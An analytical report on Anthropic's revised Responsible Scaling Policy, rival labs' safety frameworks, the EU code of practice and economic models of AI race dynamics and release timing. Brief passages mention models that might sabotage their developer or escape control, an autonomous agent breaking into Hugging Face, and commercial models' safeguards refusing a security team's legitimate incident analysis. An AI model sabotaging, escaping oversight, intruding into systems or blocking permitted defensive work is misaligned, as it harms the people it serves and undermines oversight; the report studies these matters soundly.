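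### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean Anthropic would stop if its safeguards were not ready.

The policy had an escape clause, though. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how it grew. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor rushing towards a catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also have pressed the US government to regulate. The clause was in a footnote,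 and many people thought the promise to pause was unconditional.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise. Anthropic argued that it faced a collective action problem, because the total risk from AI depends on what every developer does. If one company paused to build safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful developers would determine how fast AI advanced, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. That could leave the world less safe. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

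Anthropic therefore split its old promises into two groups. It will carry out some plans whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its existing filters and access controls against chemical and biological weapons. The more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop a well-equipped government from stealing a model's parameters, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" these alone.

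Williams and Freund point out that under the old policy, Anthropic began with a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors did less. Now it begins with a lower level and has to do more only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. They report a second reason for the change. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it.

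Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Its policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4, from July, as current.

### When a model counts as "highly capable"

The two commitments in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that can force a delay apply only to "highly capable" models. The policy uses this term only for models that cross the threshold for automated AI research, not for all frontier models. A model that was only very good at hacking would not count, and the policy did not require Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

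A model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic can also declare the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research plausibly caused much of the increase. In the company's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. At double speed, they would fit two years' progress into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

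Anthropic has rewritten this definition twice. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) compared progress with the pace the company would expect without much help from AI. Version 3.4 added a comparison with the fastest sustained pace the company had ever seen without such help. It also requires that the trend "seems likely" to speed up further, while version 3.1 required only that it could speed up. Both changes make the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture AI improving itself at a growing rate, and that steady progress would not qualify even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

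By the summer, Anthropic was close to the threshold. It estimated in its August risk report that progress had sped up by a factor of less than 2. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks were low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

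On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that the company based this claim on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on any current model. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it was not certain. It has not named a model that does, or said when it expects to have one.

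### The three cases in Appendix A

Appendix A of the policy lists three situations in which the conduct of rivals changes what Anthropic has to do.

| Situation | What triggers the duty | What Anthropic must do | When the duty ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | When it can make that argument, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
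| Rivals have strong safety measures | It has "strong evidence" that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of the same kind | Delay its own highly capable models as needed until its overall protection is at least as good as theirs | When it has matched them, as far as it can tell |
| A rival has a better measure | It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt for similar effort or less | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything | No stated end, but presumably when it has matched the safeguard |

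Anthropic has to wait while ahead only if it has clear evidence about its competitors, but it can stop waiting once it no longer believes that its lead is significant. It does not define "soon" or "significant", and it makes both judgements itself.

The duty could be very demanding while it lasts. For a model past the research threshold, the recommended argument would require Anthropic to show that theft by governments, sabotage by its own staff (including its chief executive) and dangerous goals in the model are each unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic may not be able to show this before a rival catches up. In that case, the delay would last only as long as Anthropic's lead, and the company could then release the model without having made the argument.

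Anthropic's duty to match careful rivals applies only if "every" competitor has strong safeguards. If two competitors have excellent safeguards and a third has poor ones, Anthropic does not have to delay to match the best two. It may still have to try to copy particular safeguards, because that duty applies when even one competitor has better ones and is not limited to highly capable models.

These duties are a minimum. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it might also pause in other circumstances, and it now says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. In November 2026 it delayed training its latest model over safety concerns, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

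### How marginal-risk reasoning works

In marginal-risk reasoning, a company judges a model by the danger it adds beyond what existing models already pose. When OpenAI reasoned this way about the full GPT-2, it compared the model only with smaller versions of GPT-2. If a company compares its model with rivals' models instead, the same reasoning can let it release a model that it considers dangerous.

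Suppose two companies sell models that could help someone build a weapon, and neither model has good filters. The chance of a successful attack is 10% a year if at least one unfiltered model is on sale, and 2% if none is. Each company can truthfully say that adding filters to its own model would not reduce the risk, because attackers would switch to the other company's model. But if both added filters, the risk would fall by eight percentage points.

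Anthropic tries to deal with this by reporting two kinds of risk. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) defines marginal risk as what Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and absolute risk as the risk there would be if all developers had models and practices like Anthropic's. In the example, each company's marginal risk is zero while the absolute risk is 10%. A company that published only the marginal figure would hide the 10% risk. In the report, Anthropic rated the risks low in every category it assessed, so it did not need to rely on what other developers were doing.

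If Anthropic ever judges the absolute risk to be high and carries on partly because its marginal risk is low, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', show how the comparison affected the decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and list what the company has done to warn the public and push for regulation. Normally, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy approve a risk report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too.

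The company's leaders then have to persuade two more groups, one of which exists to protect the company's public mission. But someone at Anthropic still has to decide that marginal risk played a "major" role. A company that wanted to avoid the extra approval could also argue that the absolute risk was low.

The reasoning makes most sense for misuse, because an attacker turned away by one company can often go to another. It makes less sense for a model that might sabotage its developer or escape its control. Each such model is a separate source of danger, so a rival's carelessness does not make a company's own model less likely to go wrong.

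### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

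This clause works in the opposite direction from Anthropic's Appendix A. OpenAI starts with a full set of required safeguards and may reduce them if a rival is careless. The clause is closer to Anthropic's former escape clause, but has more conditions. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless rival's prevents an outright collapse in standards, but it would not prevent a gradual decline, because a rival with almost no safeguards is easy to beat. The requirement to announce the change may matter more, since customers, journalists and regulators would learn that OpenAI had lowered its standards.

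Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little for society unless every relevant developer adopts them, and said its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. Anthropic made a very similar argument in 2026. DeepMind did not list situations in which it would have to do more because it was ahead or because a rival was being careful.

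Meta took rivals into account less directly. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta said it would stop developing a model if the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack and Meta could not reduce the danger enough. The word "uniquely" favours companies that release later. The first model to make an attack possible could meet this condition, while an equally capable model released six months later might not, because attackers could already get the same help from the first.

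In August 2025, xAI instead set fixed limits for its own models. For example, it aimed to release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information. A fixed limit is easy to check and stays the same when a competitor releases a riskier model. But it also stays the same whether a company is ahead of its rivals or behind them, even though an answer from the leader's model may be far more useful to an attacker.

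### The EU's lighter treatment of similar models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets companies skip some outside testing based on another kind of comparison. Companies can sign the code to help show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that signed that chapter must normally have qualified outside evaluators test their most capable models. They can skip this for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model already judged safe.

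The older model, which the code calls a safe reference model, must have passed the code's full risk assessment or been on the market before the code came out. The company must also know the older model's design, abilities and safeguards well. The new model qualifies only if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question. It must also score no more than negligibly higher than the older model on relevant benchmarks and have no other known feature that would materially raise the risk.

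A model ahead of all others will usually fail the benchmark condition in the areas where it leads. It might still qualify in other areas, because the company compares models separately for each risk. A model with a large lead in hacking but no advance in biology could need outside testing for the first but not the second.

In practice, this mostly benefits companies releasing modest updates to their own models. A company that has just caught up with a rival can point to the rival's model only if it knows that model in detail. The code assumes that a company has this knowledge of its own models, but of other models only if it has all the necessary information, including the parameters.

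The code also does not let a model with unacceptable risks serve as a reference, however many people use it. Under marginal-risk reasoning such as OpenAI's clause, by contrast, a rival's dangerous model can justify weaker safeguards.

### Who has to wait

The situations below show how Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies differ. In each, the company has a model past its own policy's threshold for automated AI research.

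| Situation | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Clear leader | Must wait until it can show that the risk is contained, or until its lead ends | Must wait until the required safeguards are in place |
| Leader that is unsure of its rivals | No duty to wait under Appendix A | Must wait until the required safeguards are in place |
| Slightly behind, and every relevant rival is careful | Must wait until its protection is as good as theirs | Must wait until the required safeguards are in place |
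| Slightly behind a careless rival | No duty to wait under Appendix A | May lower its safeguards, but must keep them above the rival's |

A clear leader has the strictest duties under both policies. Anthropic would have to hold back the model and stop further development if necessary. OpenAI could not use its exception, because no rival would have released anything comparable. But the companies' thresholds differ. OpenAI counts a model as "High" in self-improvement if it is worth as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and as "Critical" if, among other things, it cuts the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, falls somewhere between the two. A model at that level would need OpenAI's "High" safeguards, but OpenAI would halt development over missing safeguards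 only at the "Critical" level.

Waiting could be expensive for a clear leader. A 12-week delay in releasing a model that would raise sales by 20% would cost a company of Anthropic's size about $3.1 billion, on top of the cost of pausing development.

Uncertainty has opposite effects under the two policies. Anthropic has to wait only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, so uncertainty leaves it free to proceed. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if it can confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model, so it has to keep them if it is unsure. Anthropic seems to face this uncertainty in December 2026. It may soon have a highly capable model, but OpenAI also has strong unreleased models and wants to automate AI research, so Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that OpenAI was far behind.

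For a company that is slightly behind, much depends on how the leader behaves. If all its relevant competitors have made a convincing public case for their safety, Anthropic has to match them before it releases its own model, even if it falls further behind as a result. If one of them is careless, Anthropic no longer has this duty. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a company whose model trails in hacking or weapons capabilities could find it easier to release if attackers could get similar help elsewhere, whether or not the leader was careful. A careful leader with good filters would make such help less likely to be available.

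### Whether these promises can bind a company

The commitment that applies to a clear leader depends on evidence about rivals that a company rarely has. Public test scores do not cover the models that rivals keep in-house. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive private data, but it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version to avoid helping other developers. Even with access to that data, METR remained very unsure how to interpret the evidence. OpenAI sees only the public version, so it knows far less about Anthropic than METR does, and Anthropic presumably knows similarly little about OpenAI.

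The commitment could still apply in a clear case, such as a company with a lead of a year or more. But recent leads among the largest American developers have lasted weeks or a few months, so if "soon" means within about three months, Anthropic might never have the evidence that would require it to wait.

The company also has a reason not to look very hard at how far ahead it is. Under the old policy, it had an incentive to avoid declaring that a threshold had been crossed, and part of that incentive remains. It would have to delay if it concluded that it was far ahead with a highly capable model, but not if it concluded that its rivals were probably close. Its announcement in November counts somewhat against this worry, because Anthropic declared the threshold met before it had to, during a share sale, when its own researchers could reasonably have said that the evidence was unclear. But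 the declaration did not force Anthropic to wait, because the company made no claim in it about rivals.

DeepMind and Anthropic could also each keep weak safeguards by citing the other's, without breaking a promise. DeepMind's safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones, and Anthropic does not have to match careful competitors if any relevant competitor is careless. These rules would help maintain high standards if every company had already reached them, because none would have an excuse to lower its own, but they give companies little reason to go first. OpenAI's clause is better in this respect because the company must keep its full safeguards until someone else has released a dangerous model without comparable protection.

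Williams and Freund worry about a more direct effect. If Anthropic calls its old promises unrealistic, other companies may weaken theirs too, without adding the detailed risk reports that Anthropic introduced to compensate. Eleven other companies had adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first in 2023, and many had modelled theirs on it.

Finally, a company can rewrite its promises. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between February and July 2026. Some of the changes added oversight, such as the Trust's power to request an outside review, while others reduced what Anthropic had to do. Earlier, in May 2025, it narrowed one of its security standards to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, eight days before it released Claude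 Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic argued that such theft had little bearing on the dangers the standard was meant to address. That may be right, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether the company was correcting the standard or making a convenient exception.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including the one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He also asks whether the company benefited from people who believed those commitments. Employees may have joined and politicians may have trusted it partly because of them. Williams and Freund are more forgiving, because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. But they agree that the company let people believe the promise was firmer than it was, and that people may trust its new promises less as a result.

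### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic argues that keeping its old, firmer promise would have been worse than dropping it. Honouring it might have forced Anthropic to stop while less careful companies carried on. Using its escape clause would have given Anthropic a reason to play down the risk of its own models to justify going ahead. Williams and Freund consider these alternatives and prefer Anthropic's decision to drop the promise and explain why.

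The argument is strongest when rivals are less careful and would soon build the same thing anyway. A pause would then gain little time and leave customers, researchers and political influence to those rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a general halt partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also thinks a leading company can raise safety standards across the industry, since competitors copy safety practices that help it recruit staff. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

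The argument is weaker when the company is well ahead, because it can wait a while and still be in front. Appendix A reflects this by calling for a clear leader to delay. The argument also doesn't account for how a pause might change other people's behaviour. Williams and Freund think a company that gave up sales because it considered its own model too dangerous would send a credible signal, and that this might have prompted governments to act. A risk report with the same conclusion would get much less attention if the company released the model anyway.

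Amodei concedes that a company can still influence its rivals by example without leading, though less powerfully, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic is encouraging its rivals to race on ability as well as on safety. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low. Someone who thinks those standards are nearly good enough would see more benefit in Anthropic leading.

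If no company can safely wait alone, rules that bind all of them would solve more of the problem than any one company's policy could. In March, Williams and Freund criticised Anthropic for doing less to promote such rules than its own reasoning required. Amodei's November essay partly answers them by proposing laws on testing, outside evaluators and limits on the speed of AI-driven research. The evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has already begun working with some. If its competitors did the same, the evaluators might be able to confirm which company was ahead and which had strong safeguards, provided the companies let them publish their findings.

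## What do economic models say about when a leader should release?

Economists analyze release timing by comparing what a company gains and loses by waiting another month. The best release date depends on the assumptions, above all those about what rivals do.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a company has finished a model that leads the market. Each month of waiting costs it $1 billion in sales, about what a company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would lose each month by delaying a model that raised sales by 20%. Releasing the model now carries an expected loss of $10 billion from lawsuits, lost trust and emergency repairs. Safety work reduces that expected loss to $10e^(−0.3w) billion after w months, so each month removes about 26% of the remaining expected loss.

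Each month of waiting costs $1 billion. The first month reduces the expected loss by $2.6 billion, the fourth by just over $1 billion, and the fifth by $0.8 billion. The total cost is lowest when a little more waiting saves exactly what it costs. If w is the wait in months, this happens when 3e^(−0.3w) = 1, so w = ln(3)/0.3, or about 3.7 months. The total cost is then $7 billion, compared with $10 billion for an immediate release.

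With pre-emption added to the model, the leader also faces a 10% chance each month that a rival releases a comparable model first and takes $20 billion of lasting business. The first month of waiting then costs $2.9 billion and still saves only $2.6 billion. Shorter and longer waits also cost more than they save, so the leader now does best to release immediately.

That result depends on the assumption that the rival would take $20 billion. If the rival would take $10 billion, the company should wait 1.6 months. An earlier estimate put the loss at $2.6 billion if a rival halved the new model's benefit for 20 weeks. With that figure, the best wait is 3.1 months, not much shorter than with no rival.

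A company therefore needs to know whether the business it loses will come back. The evidence is mixed. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) finds that a leading version's share of revenue on OpenRouter halves within twelve weeks, mostly because rivals release newer versions. A rival's winning model soon loses ground too. But the paper also finds that when a developer pulls ahead, the revenue it gains shows no measurable decline within a year, because the developer's later versions retain that revenue.

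So far the company has counted only its own losses. Suppose the release also exposes outsiders to $20 billion of expected harm, which safety work reduces at the same rate. A company that had to pay for both its own losses and the harm to outsiders, $30 billion in total, would wait 4.6 months, even with the rival threatening to take $20 billion of business.

A longer wait would be better for society. When a rival wins the business, customers still get a comparable model, so the $20 billion shifts from one company to another and is not lost. If the $1 billion of monthly sales represents what customers lose while they wait, the best wait for society is ln(9)/0.3, or about 7.3 months.

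| What the decision-maker counts | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Company's own losses, no rival | 3.7 months |
| Company's own losses, and a rival that could take $10 billion | 1.6 months |
| Company's own losses, and a rival that could take $20 billion | None |
| All harm, and a rival that could take $20 billion | 4.6 months |
| All harm, ignoring business that moves between companies | 7.3 months |

The 7.3-month delay could be too long. If the rival's model is just as dangerous, the leader's delay protects outsiders only until the rival releases. Customers also usually value a product at more than they pay for it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the business developers take from each other is worth about three quarters of that extra value. They therefore find too little investment in new models, but their comparison leaves out the people a model harms.

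### Racing to the precipice

The rival in the example does not react to anything the company does. In a racing model, every competitor chooses how careful to be, knowing that the others are choosing too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early and influential model of this kind.

In one model, several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of skill minus safety finishes first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

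A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility between the teams. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

If every team's skill is public, the most skilled team wins, and its safety level equals its lead divided by e, the hostility between teams, up to a maximum of 1. When e is 1, a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. With half the hostility, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6. To overtake the leader, the runner-up would have to set its safety level below the leader's by the full lead, and it would rather lose than accept that much danger.

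The table applies their formulas to teams with maximum hostility (e = 1) and μ = 2, which means the range of skill is twice the most that a team can gain by dropping its precautions.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster, 2 teams | Chance of disaster, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. When teams know each other's skill, for example, having more of them makes it more likely that one is close behind the leader. The exception is when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

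The risk also rises when teams know their own or each other's skill. Teams that know neither all choose the same level of safety. Once they know, a weak team or a leader with a close rival has a reason to take fewer precautions. Knowing nothing is always safest in this model, but when hostility is low and skill matters little, knowing every team's skill can be safer than each team knowing only its own.

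The directions of these effects follow from the structure of the race, but the percentages are only results for chosen values. Armstrong and colleagues did not fit the model to any industry. Their most important assumption is a single race with one winner. Today's leading companies overtake each other every few months, so coming second hurts them much less, and the pressure to skimp on safety should be weaker than in a one-time race.

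### Whether a shared disaster makes companies stop

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that companies can fail to hold back even if a disaster would ruin them all, however large the disaster is.

Suppose two companies can each deploy a powerful AI at a cost of 10. Deployment is safe half the time and otherwise causes a disaster that costs each company 100. If the first to deploy wins a prize of V when deployment is safe, going first is worth 0.5V − 50 − 10 on average. Going second is worth −50, because the disaster hits the follower too. The expected loss of 50 from a disaster is the same either way, so a company prefers to go first whenever the prize is worth more than 20. But it expects to gain only if the prize is worth more than 120. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region", where both companies race although each expects to lose.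 If the disaster costs 1,000 instead, the region runs from 20 to 1,020.

A company that thinks it is safer than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it believes its own deployment has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance, going first reduces its expected loss by 10 when a disaster would cause a loss of 100, and by 100 when the loss would be 1,000. Anthropic makes a similar case for staying at the frontier.

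Tan finds two remedies. One is liability that falls only on the company that deployed the AI, which works because it does not cancel out. The other is sharing the prize with the follower. With the numbers above, the suicide region disappears once the follower gets about 45%. In the current AI market, the follower already gets a good deal of it, since many customers use several suppliers.

The disaster cancels out only because the rival is certain to deploy an equally dangerous system if the company waits. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, two companies can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and each can see what the other has done. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and when the more capable company's AI gets ahead of it, both companies face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

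Fudenberg and Koh find three outcomes:

- If the risk is low, the companies race.
- If it is moderate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If it is high, racing breaks down and holding back can last without any government rule.

When the leader holds back, it advances to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. The follower keeps going at full speed. The leader gives up its lead by pausing, but it pauses only for as long as doing so is worth it.

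The structure of the models therefore implies that the risk of a shared disaster can deter companies that can watch and respond to each other. Neither paper estimates the real risk, so whether it is low, moderate or high remains an empirical question.

Fudenberg and Koh also reach a conclusion about information that is nearly the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues'. They find that holding back becomes harder when companies can hide their internal models for a while, because one company could build a large lead before the other noticed. The conclusions differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' older model choose once and never get to respond. AI companies constantly revise their plans, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably a better guide to whether companies should disclose models like Anthropic's Model 2.

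### The hurdle for one more month

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) estimates how much faster companies develop AI when they race than when they coordinate. It covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three labs each choose what share of their computing to devote to making AI more capable. A lab that devotes a larger share finishes sooner, which improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves it less time to learn how to make its AI safe. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

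The hurdle is the reduction in risk that would persuade a lab to delay release by one more month. Gan measures risk as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of 0.12, or 12%, corresponds to about an 11% chance of catastrophe.

Labs that coordinate accept a month's delay if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.25%, the monthly rate at which they discount future income. If the labs decide separately and a lottery awards the prize, the threshold rises to 0.75%, because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds.

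When speed also affects who wins the prize, the hurdle rises to 8.3%. The extra 7.5 percentage points come from multiplying how strongly an early finish improves a lab's odds (0.075), the number of rivals (2), and the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5). Coordinated labs would readily accept a month's delay that lowered the total hazard by 2%, but racing labs would reject it.

| Arrangement | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
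|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, prize by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A lab that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If only one of the three labs adopts the 0.06% level, its rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35% of computing, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 would not slow this race, because it leaves each lab free to choose its speed.

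In Gan's model, labs race because they are in a contest for a prize and because they ignore part of the hazard they add. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and coordination, lowering the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. If the labs already count all the hazard they add, removing the contest closes only 39% of the original gap. The order matters because a lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard gives three times as much weight to every benefit of speed, including the prize. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

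Much of this comes from the calibration. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumes that racing labs spend half their computing on capability research and sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. At that level of research, another month of delay would lower the hazard by 8.3%. The other forces account for only 0.75%, so the contest has to account for the rest, which makes its large role close to an assumption.

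If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders of removal, the figure is 44%. If the chance is below about 12%, no contest, however strong, makes the labs choose the assumed level of research. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5% to 10%, though those estimates did not assume a takeoff at full speed.

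The model's structure alone implies only that when labs compete for a prize and share the damage, each lab requires a larger reduction in risk to wait than the group would, and that adding labs increases the reduction each requires. This speeds up development only if a month of delay is also worth more when labs do more research, which is true in the main calibration but not in all of them. The labs in this model also earn nothing from customers during the period. A company with a finished product would lose sales by waiting, so it would require an even larger reduction in risk.

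### Giving defenders the model first

In these models, a company uses the delay to make its own AI safer. If the AI is good at hacking, the delay may be more valuable to people who need time to fix their software than to the company. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between a lab, a defender and an attacker.

The lab moves first. It can release its new AI to both sides at once, give it to the defender some weeks early, or withhold it from both. The defender and the attacker then act at the same time in weekly rounds, for up to 48 weeks. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, after which users take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from a shipped patch. The lab wants to limit the damage to the defender, but its payoff falls with every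 week that it keeps the AI from the attacker.

Each attempt at a step succeeds with a probability that depends on which AI the player has. For example, a step with a 25% chance of success each week takes four weeks on average. Adding up the steps at the paper's rates gives the following average times.

| Defender uses | Attacker uses | Weeks to ship a patch | Weeks to write an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
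| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos Preview | 10 | 7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 12 |

Releasing Mythos Preview to everyone would speed up both the attacker and the defender but widen the attacker's lead from about one week to three. Giving the defender early access would let it finish first. Withholding the AI from both would leave the attacker's lead at about one week.

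Landolt and colleagues solved the game for four successive upgrades, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, with 150 random draws of the success rates for each. Early access was the lab's best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, most often for Mythos Preview. The best head start for that model was 12 weeks with one flaw to fix and 24 weeks with two. In the two-flaw case, early access made attacks about a fifth less frequent than a public release would.

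The draws behind the 80% to 95% varied only the success rates, so that range is not the probability that early access is right in practice. The success rates came from five simulated experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, all running on GPT-5.1. Their disagreement may be a poor measure of how far the estimates are from the truth. Landolt and colleagues also had no data on what a delay costs a lab. They tried a range of values, and for their main calculations they used one that makes a limited head start the best choice.

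The argument for giving defenders a head start is stronger than the argument for any particular length. A defender has more steps to complete than an attacker, and a better AI does not make users install patches faster, so giving both sides the same improvement does little for the defender. But the attacker in this game stays a full generation behind until the lab decides otherwise. In reality, a rival's release can cut the head start short, as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 partly did to Project Glasswing. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs to later work.

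### When withholding hurts defenders more than attackers

Attackers can also look for a substitute by stealing or distilling a model, buying access through a reseller or using another developer's product. A government agency or a criminal group can often do this faster than a small hospital. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares four options: controlled access, a head start for selected defenders followed by publication of the weights, immediate open-weight release with default safeguards, and immediate open-weight release with few restrictions.

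Withholding a model gives sophisticated attackers an access advantage if and only if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. In Commey's baseline, attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders take 1.43 years. After a year of restriction, 39% of these attackers and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute, and these are the ones an immediate release would have helped. In this case, immediate release adds more capability to defenders than to attackers if the model is at least 78% as useful for defence as for attack.

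Release can also help attackers more than defenders. If attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, an immediate release adds almost four times as much capability to attackers as to defenders. Even when release helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers, it may still do more harm than good, because it also reaches casual attackers who would never have found a substitute.

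Commey describes a case from July 2026 in which restrictions hindered a defender. An autonomous agent had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's security team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis on its own computers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. One incident does not show how often this happens, and Hugging Face still recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models.

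A head start works only if defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a yearly rate μ, attackers find substitutes at a yearly rate λ and the head start lasts τ years, the probability that it works is μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)). With Commey's baseline rates of 2.5 for defenders and 0.95 for attackers, the 24-week head start that Landolt and colleagues suggest would have a 58% chance of working, and Project Glasswing's nine-week head start would have a 33% chance. If defenders are slow and attackers quick, with rates of 0.5 and 4, even an unlimited head start would have only an 11% chance.

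The formula follows from the assumption that each side has a constant chance of success over time. The rates are illustrative because nobody has measured how long attackers or defenders take to find a good substitute. Commey therefore compared the policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 44%, a head start in 31%, controlled access in 18% and open weights with few restrictions in 7%.

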